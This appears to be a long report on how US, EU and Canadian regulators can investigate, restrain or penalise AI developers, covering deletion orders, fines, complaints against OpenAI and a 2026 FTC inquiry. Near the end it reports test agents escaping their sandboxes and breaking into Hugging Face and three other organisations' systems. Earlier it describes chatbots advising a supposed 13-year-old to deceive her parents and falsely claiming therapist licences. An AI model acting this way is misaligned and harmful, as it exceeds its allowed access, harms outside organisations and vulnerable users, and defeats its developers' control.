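The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees only the EU's own institutions, has had the sharpest increase in complaints. He received 2,725 in 2025, up from 555 in 2024, and linked the rise to AI tools. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* that only 133 were admissible. Admissible complaints rose by 23% while the total nearly quintupled, so most of the extra work was reading complaints that belonged elsewhere.

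Staff and funding have not kept up with the number of complaints. The Irish authority's funding rose by less than 4% in 2025, to €29.12 million. It concluded 12% more cases than in 2024 but about 4,400 fewer than it received, and it acknowledges that the volume has slowed its responses. Brennan (2026) reported in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* that its commissioners now ask people to "submit something short and to the point".

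Greece's data protection authority was already falling behind in 2024, when it received 1,820 complaints and completed 1,422, according to its annual report, *Ετήσια Έκθεση Πεπραγμένων Αρχής Προστασίας Δεδομένων Προσωπικού Χαρακτήρα έτους 2024* (2025). By October 2026 it was warning publicly about a significant rise in AI-written complaints, some of which contained invented information. Koumpouras (2026) reported in *Αρχή Προστασίας Δεδομένων* that the authority has few specialists and expects no noticeable improvement in handling times for at least a year.

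The FTC can leave such complaints in a database, but a European authority has to assess each one and can't easily turn away people who complain often. Austria's authority tried to reject a complaint from a man who had filed 77 in about twenty months. In January 2025 the Court of Justice ruled (C-416/23) that the number of complaints alone does not make them excessive and that the authority must show an abusive intention. Someone who complains in good faith about a chatbot's bad legal advice has no such intention, though the authority can still reject a complaint that is manifestly unfounded.

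Authorities can, however, choose which cases to take first. The Greek authority now prioritizes cases by their importance and how widely they matter. Under that policy, a well-documented complaint about a model that millions of people use might be handled sooner, while a complaint about a false answer to one person could wait longer.

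## What can the agencies order a company to do?

No consumer or data protection authority has to approve an AI model before its release, but some can stop one. A European data protection authority can ban a company from using personal data, which in practice can shut down a chatbot in that country. The FTC and the state attorneys general have to persuade a judge first. For the most part, Canada's federal privacy commissioner can only recommend changes. The table lists their powers, roughly in order of force.

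| Power | FTC | State attorneys general | EU data protection authorities | Canada's federal privacy commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding information | Civil investigative demands and 6(b) orders, which courts enforce | Similar demands in most states, which courts enforce | Orders for information, audits, access to data and premises | Can summon witnesses, demand documents and enter business premises |
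| Interim measures | Can ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction | Can ask a state court for one | Can limit or ban data use temporarily; can bypass the lead authority for up to three months in urgent cases | None |
| Final orders | Consent orders, orders after a contested hearing, permanent injunctions from a court | Settlements and court injunctions | Orders to change or stop data use or to erase data | Recommendations and voluntary compliance agreements; the Federal Court can order changes |
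| Money | Usually no penalty for a first breach of Section 5; penalties for breaking an order; refunds by a slow route | Penalties for a first breach in many states; refunds | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No fines; the Federal Court can award damages |

### Demanding information

In consumer protection cases, FTC staff have to use civil investigative demands instead of subpoenas. Unlike a subpoena, a demand can make a company answer questions in writing. The FTC could ask a developer to list every safety test it ran on a model, with the results and the names of the people who approved the release. The FTC can also serve a demand on a foreign company that no US court has jurisdiction over, though the company may not answer.

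A company that defies a court order to comply with an agency's demand risks penalties for contempt. 6(b) orders also carry a separate penalty. If a company still hasn't responded thirty days after the FTC sends a notice of default, it owes money for each further day it fails to respond. Demands like those the FTC sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 don't stop a company from selling its products.

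European authorities can also audit a company and enter its premises to examine the equipment that processes the data. Canada's commissioner has comparable powers during an investigation, including taking evidence under oath. A court can fine a company up to C$100,000 for obstructing the investigation.

### Interim measures

An investigation can easily outlast a product launch, so anyone hoping to stop a release needs an agency that can act before its case is finished. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC seek an injunction against a company that is "about to violate" the law. A preliminary injunction lasts until the FTC's own proceedings end. In deciding whether to grant one, the judge considers how likely the FTC is to win and how the injunction would affect the company and the public. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *The Deletion Remedy* that the FTC, unlike a private plaintiff,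 doesn't have to prove an injury that money could not repair. If the FTC has not issued charges when the injunction is granted, it must do so within twenty days or lose the injunction.

Congress did not specify how close "about to" is. In a 2019 case against the drug company Shire ViroPharma, a federal appeals court held that the FTC could not sue under section 13(b) over conduct that had ended years earlier merely because the company might repeat it. An announced launch date would be better evidence of an imminent violation, though a rumour about a model still in training probably wouldn't be enough.

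The FTC regularly uses Section 13(b) to hold up mergers. It learns of large mergers in time because companies have to notify the government, wait a set number of days and answer any follow-up questions before completing the deal. Section 5 imposes no such duty on companies releasing a new model, so the FTC depends on announcements, leaks and complaints.

Even if the FTC won an injunction, the release might go ahead. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical chatbot company, announces a launch for next month while its sales page still promises safety tests it hasn't run. The FTC could argue that Larch is about to deceive new subscribers. But Larch could avoid deceiving them by deleting the promise, and a judge who wanted to restrain the company no more than necessary might order only the deletion, in which case the untested model would launch on schedule. If the FTC could show that substantial injury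 was likely, an unfairness claim would give the judge a better reason to hold back the model itself.

State attorneys general can ask their own courts for injunctions. California's unfair competition law expressly covers anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice.

In the EU, Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities ban a company from processing personal data. A company that disagrees with a ban has to go to court. The ban formally applies to the data, not the model, but a chatbot can't answer without processing what its users type, and much of that is personal data. A ban on processing users' data therefore closes the service in that country, as happened with ChatGPT in Italy in 2023. A ban that covers only training would leave existing products running. Procedure also varies by country. Ireland's authority applies to the High Court for an urgent suspension, as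 it did in 2024 over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

Under Article 66, a national authority can bypass the lead authority and adopt three-month measures in its own country. It can do so only in exceptional circumstances, when people's rights urgently need protection, and it must explain the measures to the other authorities concerned. If it thinks final measures are urgently needed, it can ask the EDPB for a binding decision, made by simple majority within two weeks. An authority can also go to the EDPB when the competent authority has failed to act in an urgent case.

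Norway's Datatilsynet, which later received Holmen's complaint, used this procedure against Meta in 2023. In July it temporarily banned Meta from targeting advertisements at people in Norway based on their online behaviour without their consent, and threatened fines of up to one million kroner a day. It then took the case to the EDPB, which in October instructed the Irish authority to impose a ban throughout the European Economic Area. The case concerned advertising, but Article 66 applies equally to AI.

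### Final orders

The FTC settles almost all of its privacy cases, so companies accept duties that no judge has examined, and courts have rarely ruled on how far the agency's powers extend. A final order generally becomes binding 60 days after the FTC serves it on the company.

One settlement came close to setting conditions for a release. From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC alleged, among other failures, that Rite Aid started using the system without testing its accuracy or even asking the suppliers about it. The settlement, announced in December 2023, bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also requires safeguards for any similar biometric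 system, which Rite Aid must stop using if it can't control the risks.

Missing tests were thus part of an unfairness case, but the FTC also had eight years of evidence that the system had harmed customers. It would have no such evidence against Larch before launch.

A European authority can order a company to make specific changes to how it processes data by a set date. It can also order the company to erase data, or it can make a temporary ban on processing permanent. For a minor breach, it may issue a reprimand instead. In cross-border cases, a final order takes longer than an urgent one because the authorities consult each other.

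Canada's federal commissioner cannot issue binding orders because Parliament designed the office as an ombudsman, someone who investigates and persuades. If a company rejects the recommendations and the case goes to the Federal Court, the judge hears the matter afresh instead of enforcing the report. Facebook rejected the commissioner's findings on the Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2019. The first judgment, in 2023, went against the commissioner, but an appeal court overturned it in 2024. Bill C-27, which would have let the commissioner issue binding orders, died when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued in January 2025. The privacy commissioners of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia can already issue such orders.

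### Deleting a model

The FTC first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019. The company, a political consultancy called Cambridge Analytica, had deceptively collected data from Facebook users and trained algorithms on it to target advertisements. Deleting only the data would have let the company keep the algorithms.

The next case concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The company said it would use facial recognition only if users switched it on, but for most users it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. Everalbum also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under the settlement that the FTC announced in January 2021, it had to delete:

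- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts;
- face embeddings (data describing facial features) from users who had not expressly consented;
- any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

Everalbum had used the same technology in services for business customers, so it stood to lose more than a feature of its app.

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, marketed its Kurbo weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their data without parental permission. In a March 2022 settlement, WW and Kurbo agreed to delete the data and destroy any model or algorithm they had built even partly with it. They had ninety days to do so and had to confirm it in a sworn statement, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a newsletter article from the law firm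 Wiley. Rite Aid had to delete its facial recognition images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

The FTC has since included similar terms in orders against several other companies, including the camera maker Ring, which could keep a model if deleting it was technically infeasible. But the FTC doesn't always require deletion. Amazon had unlawfully kept recordings of children talking to its Alexa assistant, but in 2023 the FTC let it keep the models it had already trained. Amazon only had to stop using deleted recordings to train new models or improve existing ones.

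All these companies had specialised tools. No authority appears to have ordered the deletion of a large general-purpose model. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models, but that is a private copyright lawsuit.

The FTC's usual wording would be drastic for a large language model because it covers anything a company developed "in whole or in part" from unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. The rule is reasonable for a face recognition tool trained mostly on a company's own users' photos. But he calculates that the complete works of Shakespeare make up about 0.000009% of GPT-4's reported training data. If using them had been illegal, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy a model that cost an estimated $78 million to train, even though the model would work almost as well without them.

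There are still good reasons to order a model deleted. Researchers extracted more than 10,000 verbatim passages of training data from ChatGPT, so erasing the original dataset doesn't necessarily remove the information. A company that keeps the model also keeps much of what it gained by breaking the law. Wilf-Townsend would still allow deletion orders but have courts consider how culpable the company was, how deletion would burden each side and the public, and whether a narrower order would be enough. A judge would probably weigh similar factors already, since they resemble the normal test for an injunction. When Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no court had ruled on the remedy. A large AI company would have the money and a strong reason to fight such an order.

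Companies sometimes delete models without being the target of a case. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in breach of its own privacy policy. The FTC's March 2026 settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate Match bars them from misrepresenting how they handle data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). The following month Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, confirmed that it had deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Clarifai had had the photos for twelve years by then, so it probably gave up little of commercial value.

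### Money

Section 5 does not provide for a fine for a first violation. To obtain a civil penalty, the FTC usually has to show that the company violated an earlier order, a specific FTC rule or another statute that carries penalties. WW and Kurbo paid $1.5 million because they broke the FTC's children's privacy rule. Everalbum paid no penalty because its deception of users violated only Section 5.

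In 2021, a company that violated an FTC order faced a penalty of up to $43,280 per violation. The maximum is adjusted for inflation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier order. A complaint that leads only to a mild consent order can therefore make the company's next violation much more expensive.

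If the FTC wins a contested administrative case, it can seek penalties from companies outside the case that know the practice is unlawful and engage in it anyway. If an AI company settles instead, the FTC cannot use that case to seek penalties from the company's competitors.

Getting refunds for consumers has become harder since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). The FTC had gone straight to court under section 13(b) to sue Scott Tucker over deceptive payday loans, and the judge ordered him to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement (the surrender of unlawful profits). The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that section 13(b) concerns future conduct, so a court can use it to stop a practice but not to order payment for past conduct.

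To get refunds for most Section 5 violations, the FTC now has to complete its administrative case, including any appeals, and then sue. It must also show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An AI company that made an honest but careless safety claim might owe its subscribers nothing. Wilf-Townsend argues that the ruling should not affect model deletion, which involves no payment and prevents future use.

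State attorneys general can often obtain money more easily. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and Arizona's consumer fraud law allows up to $10,000 per wilful violation. Neither requires an earlier order against the company. If a court counts each affected user as a separate violation, the total for a popular chatbot could be very large.

European authorities can also fine a company for a first breach. The maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for defying an authority's order or breaching the GDPR's basic principles, including accuracy and the need for a legal basis. For failing to do an impact assessment or to build in data protection by design, the maximum is €10 million or 2%. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €800 million for training without a legal basis, but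 up to €400 million for skipping the impact assessment, which comes closest to a safety check. The authority must keep any fine proportionate.

### How an order can be undone

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that could draft customer reviews, among other things. In September 2024 the FTC accused it of giving subscribers the means to deceive consumers and of unfairly offering a service that could produce reviews without regard for accuracy. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the Commission finalised an order banning the company from selling any service for generating reviews. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented.

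A year later, Ferguson was chairman. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or remove any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December, Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported that the agency had set aside the Rytr order. The vote was 2–0. The decision was the agency's first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

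The Commission can reopen one of its own orders when the facts or the law have changed, or when it decides that the public interest requires it. It normally has to notify the company and give it thirty days to answer. Rytr agreed to the change and waived that right, so the change needed only the commissioners' votes. An order that a federal court has approved, such as the one against WW and Kurbo, is harder to change because a judge would have to agree.

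Besides citing innovation policy, the commissioners concluded in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the 2024 charges had never described a violation of Section 5. They recognised three situations in which a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive: it created the deceptive material itself, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use the product to break the law. The FTC had not alleged that any subscriber had published a false review. The commissioners also rejected the unfairness charge because they saw no evidence of likely substantial injury and thought the tool had legitimate uses, such as producing a first draft for someone to edit.

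This weakens the part of EPIC's complaint that argues OpenAI gave others the means to mislead consumers. A complainant would now want evidence that OpenAI knew, or should have known, what particular customers were doing. The commissioners were right that someone can write a fake review with a pencil, but they gave little weight to how much cheaper AI makes it to write a thousand of them.

The FTC says it will still act against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. A complaint about a false safety claim therefore fits its current approach better than one about what other people might do with a model.

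### Could an authority block a release in advance?

If a company's impact assessment shows that a high risk remains, the company has to consult an EU data protection authority before going ahead. The authority then has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and can pause that period while it waits for information. If it thinks the plan would break the GDPR, it can use any of its Article 58 powers, including a ban, without waiting for the product to harm someone.

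But the company writes the assessment. If it concludes that its safeguards have dealt with the high risks, it need not consult anyone, and the authority may first hear of the model at launch. A developer that disagrees with its critics about the risks is therefore unlikely to consult the authority. Outsiders can help by filing a complaint that explains what the company plans to do and why its safeguards might fail. The authority can then demand the assessment, warn the company or impose a ban, if it can connect the danger to a breach of data protection law. A ban by one authority under the urgent procedure would not stop the company from launching elsewhere.

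In the United States, a judge would make the decision. The FTC or a state attorney general would need to know about the launch, prepare a case in the time left and show that the release itself would be unlawful. Canada's commissioner could ask a company to wait but could not force it to.

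## What has the US Federal Trade Commission done?

Since 2023 the FTC has opened two investigations of OpenAI, the second of which also covers Anthropic. It has also asked the Justice Department to sue Snap over a chatbot and ordered seven companies to answer questions about AI companions. By early December 2026 it had announced no charges against a frontier developer over a model and had not delayed a release. Campaign groups had complained about several of these companies beforehand, but no public evidence shows that a complaint led to any of the FTC's actions.

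### The GPT-4 complaint

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. In a letter to supporters dated 20 March, CAIDP (2023) announced that it would ask the FTC to "hit the pause button" so that laws and institutions could catch up. Two days later the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months. CAIDP instead wanted a regulator to stop commercial releases. It filed its complaint on 30 March.

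CAIDP's complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), describes GPT-4 as "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety". Much of the evidence came from OpenAI, which had published a system card with the model, describing its risks and what the company had done about them. In it, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 could reproduce demeaning stereotypes, acknowledged dangers such as disinformation and the spread of weapons, and called its own safeguards "limited" and "brittle". CAIDP argued that OpenAI had put the model on sale knowing all this, and without any independent assessment.

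The last point was too strong, because OpenAI had let outside experts test GPT-4 before launch. They included a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR, a non-profit that also figures in the 2026 investigation. But the testers were invited by OpenAI and could not have stopped the release, so CAIDP could fairly say that nobody independent had approved it.

An unfairness case under Section 5 depends on whether injury is likely, not on whether the company knew about the risk. The admissions CAIDP quoted from OpenAI's system card were good evidence that the company knew, but a list of possible dangers doesn't show how likely they are. Deception was also hard to argue, because a company that publishes its product's faults isn't obviously hiding them. CAIDP's best reply would have been that hardly any ChatGPT subscribers read the system card.

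CAIDP also relied on standards that were not binding law. It cited FTC guidance that the use of AI should be transparent, explainable and fair. It also described two sets of principles as "established public policies", a phrase EPIC would use a year and a half later. The US government had endorsed one set, from the OECD. The other, the Universal Guidelines for AI, had the support of more than 300 experts and 70 organisations, which is weak evidence that it was public policy. The Universal Guidelines were closer to what CAIDP wanted, since under them nobody should deploy an AI system before adequately evaluating it, and an institution must shut down a system that humans can no longer control.

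The part of CAIDP's complaint on children described My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. When researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl, My AI suggested how she could lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. CAIDP took this example from a letter by Senator Michael Bennet.

CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, stop further commercial releases of GPT-4, and make sure safeguards were in place. Its more detailed requests included independent assessments before and after each release, a public system for reporting incidents, and a rule setting minimum standards for generative AI.

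The FTC did not reply to the complaint. A CAIDP representative asked the agency about it and said that the group had "not even received an acknowledgement". CAIDP filed a supplement on 10 July and another, of 37 pages, in November. The second described new problems with ChatGPT and what foreign regulators had done in the meantime. By then OpenAI had opened GPT-4 to all paying developers and announced a successor, GPT-4 Turbo, so the releases CAIDP had wanted to prevent were already happening.

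### The 2023 investigation of OpenAI

On 13 July 2023 the Washington Post reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and published the agency's 20-page civil investigative demand. FTC staff wanted to know whether OpenAI had handled personal data unfairly or deceptively, and whether its models had harmed consumers, including by damaging their reputations. They asked for records of complaints about false or disparaging statements, and for details of a bug in March that had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some payment information.

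The FTC also asked where OpenAI got its training data and how it assessed risk before releasing a new model. The question about risk came close to CAIDP's main concern. OpenAI would have had to explain its safety process to an agency with legal powers, although the public would not have seen the answers. The public learned of the investigation only because someone leaked the demand. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the leak disappointing and said the company would cooperate.

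CAIDP soon claimed credit, saying that the FTC had opened the investigation it had requested and that the demand closely followed its complaint. The claim has some support, since the FTC was investigating the company CAIDP had named, under the law CAIDP had cited, three and a half months after CAIDP filed. Several subjects in the demand and the complaint also overlap, especially privacy and testing before release.

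But the FTC had other reasons to look at OpenAI. It had asked about reputation, a problem that became much more prominent after March. In April an Australian mayor threatened to sue because ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted criminal, and in June a radio host in Georgia sued over an invented accusation of embezzlement. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, had written in the New York Times in May that the agency would apply existing law to AI. On the day the news broke, she told a congressional committee that she was concerned about chatbots revealing sensitive information and defaming people.

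The July supplement is even less likely to have prompted the FTC's demand. CAIDP filed it on a Monday, and the FTC reportedly sent the demand the same week, which hardly left staff time to write 20 pages of questions and have them approved. The original complaint may have contributed, but the FTC has never said so.

The FTC has not announced charges, a settlement or a closure in its OpenAI investigation, though it may have closed the case quietly. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which led to the reversal of the Rytr order, also required the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration, including this one. The agency has not disclosed the result. It also has not said whether the investigation it opened in 2026 uses anything OpenAI handed over three years earlier.

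The FTC did make later investigations easier to start. On 21 November 2023, a week after CAIDP's second supplement, the commissioners voted 3–0 for a resolution letting staff use civil investigative demands in cases about AI products for ten years. Before that, staff might have needed a separate resolution for a case that no existing one covered. A week is very short for preparing such a resolution, and the FTC did not attribute it to a complaint, so the timing is only weak evidence that the supplement prompted the vote.

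The FTC's public AI cases in this period concerned smaller companies. In September 2024 it announced five under the name Operation AI Comply, including cases against Rytr and DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC has therefore cited a lack of testing in a deception case about a chatbot, but only where the company had made a specific promise about quality. CAIDP had no equally clear promise from OpenAI to cite.

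### EPIC's complaint about OpenAI

EPIC filed its complaint in October 2024, a week before the presidential election, and the FTC has not publicly acted on it. Within three months the agency had a new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the Rytr order and was sceptical of the theory that OpenAI gives others the means to deceive. His appointment probably hurt EPIC's chances more than any weakness in its evidence.

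A company had already changed an AI product after an EPIC complaint, without an FTC order. In November 2019 EPIC complained to the FTC about HireVue, whose software analysed job applicants' faces and voices in video interviews. EPIC's president at the time, Marc Rotenberg, later helped lead CAIDP's GPT-4 complaint. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces, although the FTC had taken no public action. HireVue said the visual analysis added little to its predictions and was not worth the concern it caused. EPIC's complaint was part of that concern, so it may well have helped, through publicity rather than the FTC's powers. OpenAI has less reason to make a similar concession, because its main models are its whole product, while HireVue dropped a feature it barely needed.

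### Snap's My AI

In the last days of the Biden administration, the FTC came the closest it has to suing over a chatbot built on a large language model. On 16 January 2025, it announced that it had referred a complaint (a set of proposed charges) against Snap to the Justice Department. The FTC generally has to offer the Justice Department any case in which it wants civil penalties. The agency said it had reason to believe that Snap was breaking the law or about to do so, and that Snap's chatbot, My AI, posed risks to young users.

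The agency does not usually announce referrals but thought announcing this one was in the public interest. It did not publish the proposed charges, so outsiders cannot tell which risks it meant or what it wanted Snap to change. Snap replied that the case rested on inaccuracies and identified no tangible harm.

Three commissioners voted for the referral. The two Republicans, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, did not take part. Ferguson published a dissent arguing that the case misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. Four days later he became chairman. The Justice Department has not publicly filed the case.

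This is one of the few times the FTC has explained how an investigation began. In 2014 it settled charges that Snapchat had misled users about whether their messages really disappeared. Someone at the agency may have remembered that CAIDP had told the FTC in March 2023 about My AI's advice to a supposed 13-year-old, but by the FTC's own account, staff found the problems with the chatbot while following up on the 2014 settlement.

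### Complaints about AI companions

In January 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, three US campaign groups, complained to the FTC about Replika, an app whose users create an AI friend or romantic partner. They accused the developer, Luka, of misrepresenting research on the app's benefits and of designing the companion to make people emotionally dependent. They also alleged that the app offered a paid upgrade at emotionally or sexually charged moments in a conversation. These allegations about advertising and sales suit Section 5 better than a general claim that a model is unsafe would.

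In June the Consumer Federation of America and more than twenty other organisations filed a complaint about therapy chatbots on Character.AI and on Meta's platform for user-made characters. Some of the characters claimed to be licensed therapists and promised confidentiality, though the companies' terms let the companies use what people typed. The groups sent the complaint to the FTC and to officials in every state, so that others could still act if one agency did not respond.

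Falsely claiming to hold a licence is plainly deceptive, but it is harder to say who made the claim. Ordinary users write most of these characters and the model improvises the rest, so the companies could argue that they never told anyone a chatbot was a therapist. The complainants tried to pre-empt this argument by making a character themselves and instructing it not to claim a licence, but it still claimed one.

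The FTC has not announced a case against Luka, Character.AI or Meta in response to either complaint. It did send orders to Character.AI and Meta that September as part of a study.

### The 2025 study of companion chatbots

On 11 September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies test chatbots for harm to children before and after release, approve characters, enforce age limits, and make money from keeping people talking. All three commissioners voted for the study, including Ferguson, who had opposed charging Snap eight months earlier.

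The therapy complaint may have influenced the list of recipients, since it named both Character.AI and Meta. The Replika complaint probably had little influence, because the study covers AI companions but leaves out Luka, the maker of Replika, which is one of the best-known companion apps.

Events in August more likely prompted the orders. Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Two weeks later, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In a statement accompanying the orders, Holyoak mentioned reports of alarming conversations between chatbots and young users, and reports that employees had warned their companies about weak protections, but she did not credit a campaign group's complaint.

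The FTC has not published any findings. Its 6(b) studies can take years. One study of social media and video companies began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024.

Some of the seven companies changed their products in the meantime. OpenAI introduced parental controls in late September 2025, but it had announced them a week after the Raine family sued, before the FTC issued its orders. The study is more likely to have influenced Character.AI, which said in October that it would stop letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators among its reasons, but it didn't name the FTC, and it was also facing questions from state officials and lawsuits from several families. The study may therefore have contributed to a substantial change for one group of users, which is more than the FTC's 2023 investigation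 visibly achieved.

### The 2026 investigation

On 30 September 2026 the New York Post reported that the FTC was investigating the leading AI companies, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed it the same day. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the investigation concerns the risk AI poses to consumers and covers OpenAI, Anthropic and others that the spokesperson would not name. The FTC is examining whether the companies broke the FTC Act.

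FTC officials have given slightly different accounts of when the agency's investigation began. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* cites a spokesperson as saying that it opened in the summer. A senior official told the New York Post that Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago", and that it came before OpenAI's trouble with Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed that incident on 21 July, ten weeks before the official spoke. If the investigation is older than the disclosure, "a few weeks" was a loose description, and the investigation probably began in late June or the first three weeks of July.

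On 14 October, two weeks after the confirmation, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The 2023 demand to OpenAI was 20 pages long. The agency asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. These details come from one unnamed source, but an FTC spokesperson confirmed that both companies had received demands concerning possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

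On 26 October the FTC went further and demanded testimony from executives at Anthropic. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) cites a spokesperson who said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not identify them. Testimony can be more useful than documents, because a lawyer can ask an executive why the company released a model despite a bad test result and follow up on the answer.

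As of early December 2026, neither the FTC nor the companies appeared to have announced any further steps, and no charges or settlement were public. This is not surprising less than two months after the first demands, and it does not indicate that the FTC has lost interest or found anything.

### The agents behind the concern

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers test them in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and broken into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). More than 1,000 agents took part. Reuters later reported that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as May.

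The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found something similar. In tests run with an outside partner, the company had told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. Brinsa (2026) writes in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that three Claude models used the connection to get into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents in late July, and the earliest dated from April. It was able to contact two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed an intrusion.

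By late September the two companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential security incidents, and nobody knew how many would turn out to be harmless. Two days before the FTC confirmed its investigation, OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in safety tests. The FTC had sent no formal demands at that point, and nothing public suggests that it asked OpenAI to hold the model back.

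These incidents explain why people were worried in the autumn, and the October demands plainly cover them. The incidents are a less convincing explanation for why the FTC began investigating. If the senior official was right about the timing, Ferguson opened the investigation before the public knew about the Hugging Face break-in and before Anthropic knew about its own incidents. The FTC might have heard about the break-in privately, or it might have started with something else and widened the investigation later.

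On the available evidence, the FTC opened this inquiry on its own initiative. No public account mentions a complaint as the origin, and the senior official attributed the decision to Ferguson. FTC staff had EPIC's complaint and about 200 consumer complaints on file and may have drawn on them, but that would not mean the complaints prompted the inquiry.

The incidents do not fit easily under consumer law, because they happened during testing of unreleased models and the immediate victims were organisations whose systems the agents entered. An unfairness case would need likely injury to consumers, for example to people whose data an agent could have reached. The demand for marketing materials suggests that staff are also considering deception. If a company had told customers that it tested dangerous abilities only in sealed environments, records of an escape could show that the statement was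 false. Brinsa expects system cards and incident logs to become evidence in this way. CAIDP tried something similar with GPT-4's system card in 2023, but unlike the FTC, it could not compel OpenAI to produce the internal records.

Ferguson's own dissent in the Snap case could be an obstacle. If he accuses a company of unfairness over what its chatbot says, the company could cite the free-speech argument he made there. That argument has less force in a case about hacking or false advertising, because neither is protected speech.

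### Is METR under investigation?

Reports on 30 September disagreed about the role of METR, the Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, described it as a target alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin, citing CBS News, reported that the FTC planned to request information from a group of organisations including METR. Such requests can go to witnesses as well as suspects.

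The second description is more plausible. METR sells no chatbot to consumers, and the FTC Act covers a non-profit only if it operates for its own profit or that of its members. The FTC would therefore struggle to charge METR under Section 5, but it can still demand information from the group. METR would be a useful source because it has studied models from several companies and could show what their developers knew. In October Curi's source said that "third party AI organizations" would receive demands later, and METR fits that description well. No public report confirms that METR has received a demand.

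If testers expect the FTC to ask for their records, some companies may share less with them, while others may take the test results more seriously. A tester that is itself under suspicion has a stronger reason to stop testing than one asked only for its records.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, the day the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, the company published its filing for a stock market listing. It warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models, according to Curi. It also expected the government to keep giving it disproportionate scrutiny.

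Companies list every serious risk they can think of in such a filing, partly to keep investors from suing them later for omitting one, so the warning is not a forecast. But Anthropic's lawyers evidently thought an FTC consumer protection case could force changes to the model itself, not just the advertising. An order to change a model's design would go beyond anything the FTC has publicly imposed on a frontier developer.

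The complaint about scrutiny is harder to assess. Anthropic was the only company the FTC named when it demanded testimony, and Curi thinks this appears to support the warning. But OpenAI received a similar document demand on the same day, and the FTC says that people at other companies have to testify too. Because the FTC has not named those companies, nobody outside the agency can tell whether it is treating Anthropic differently.

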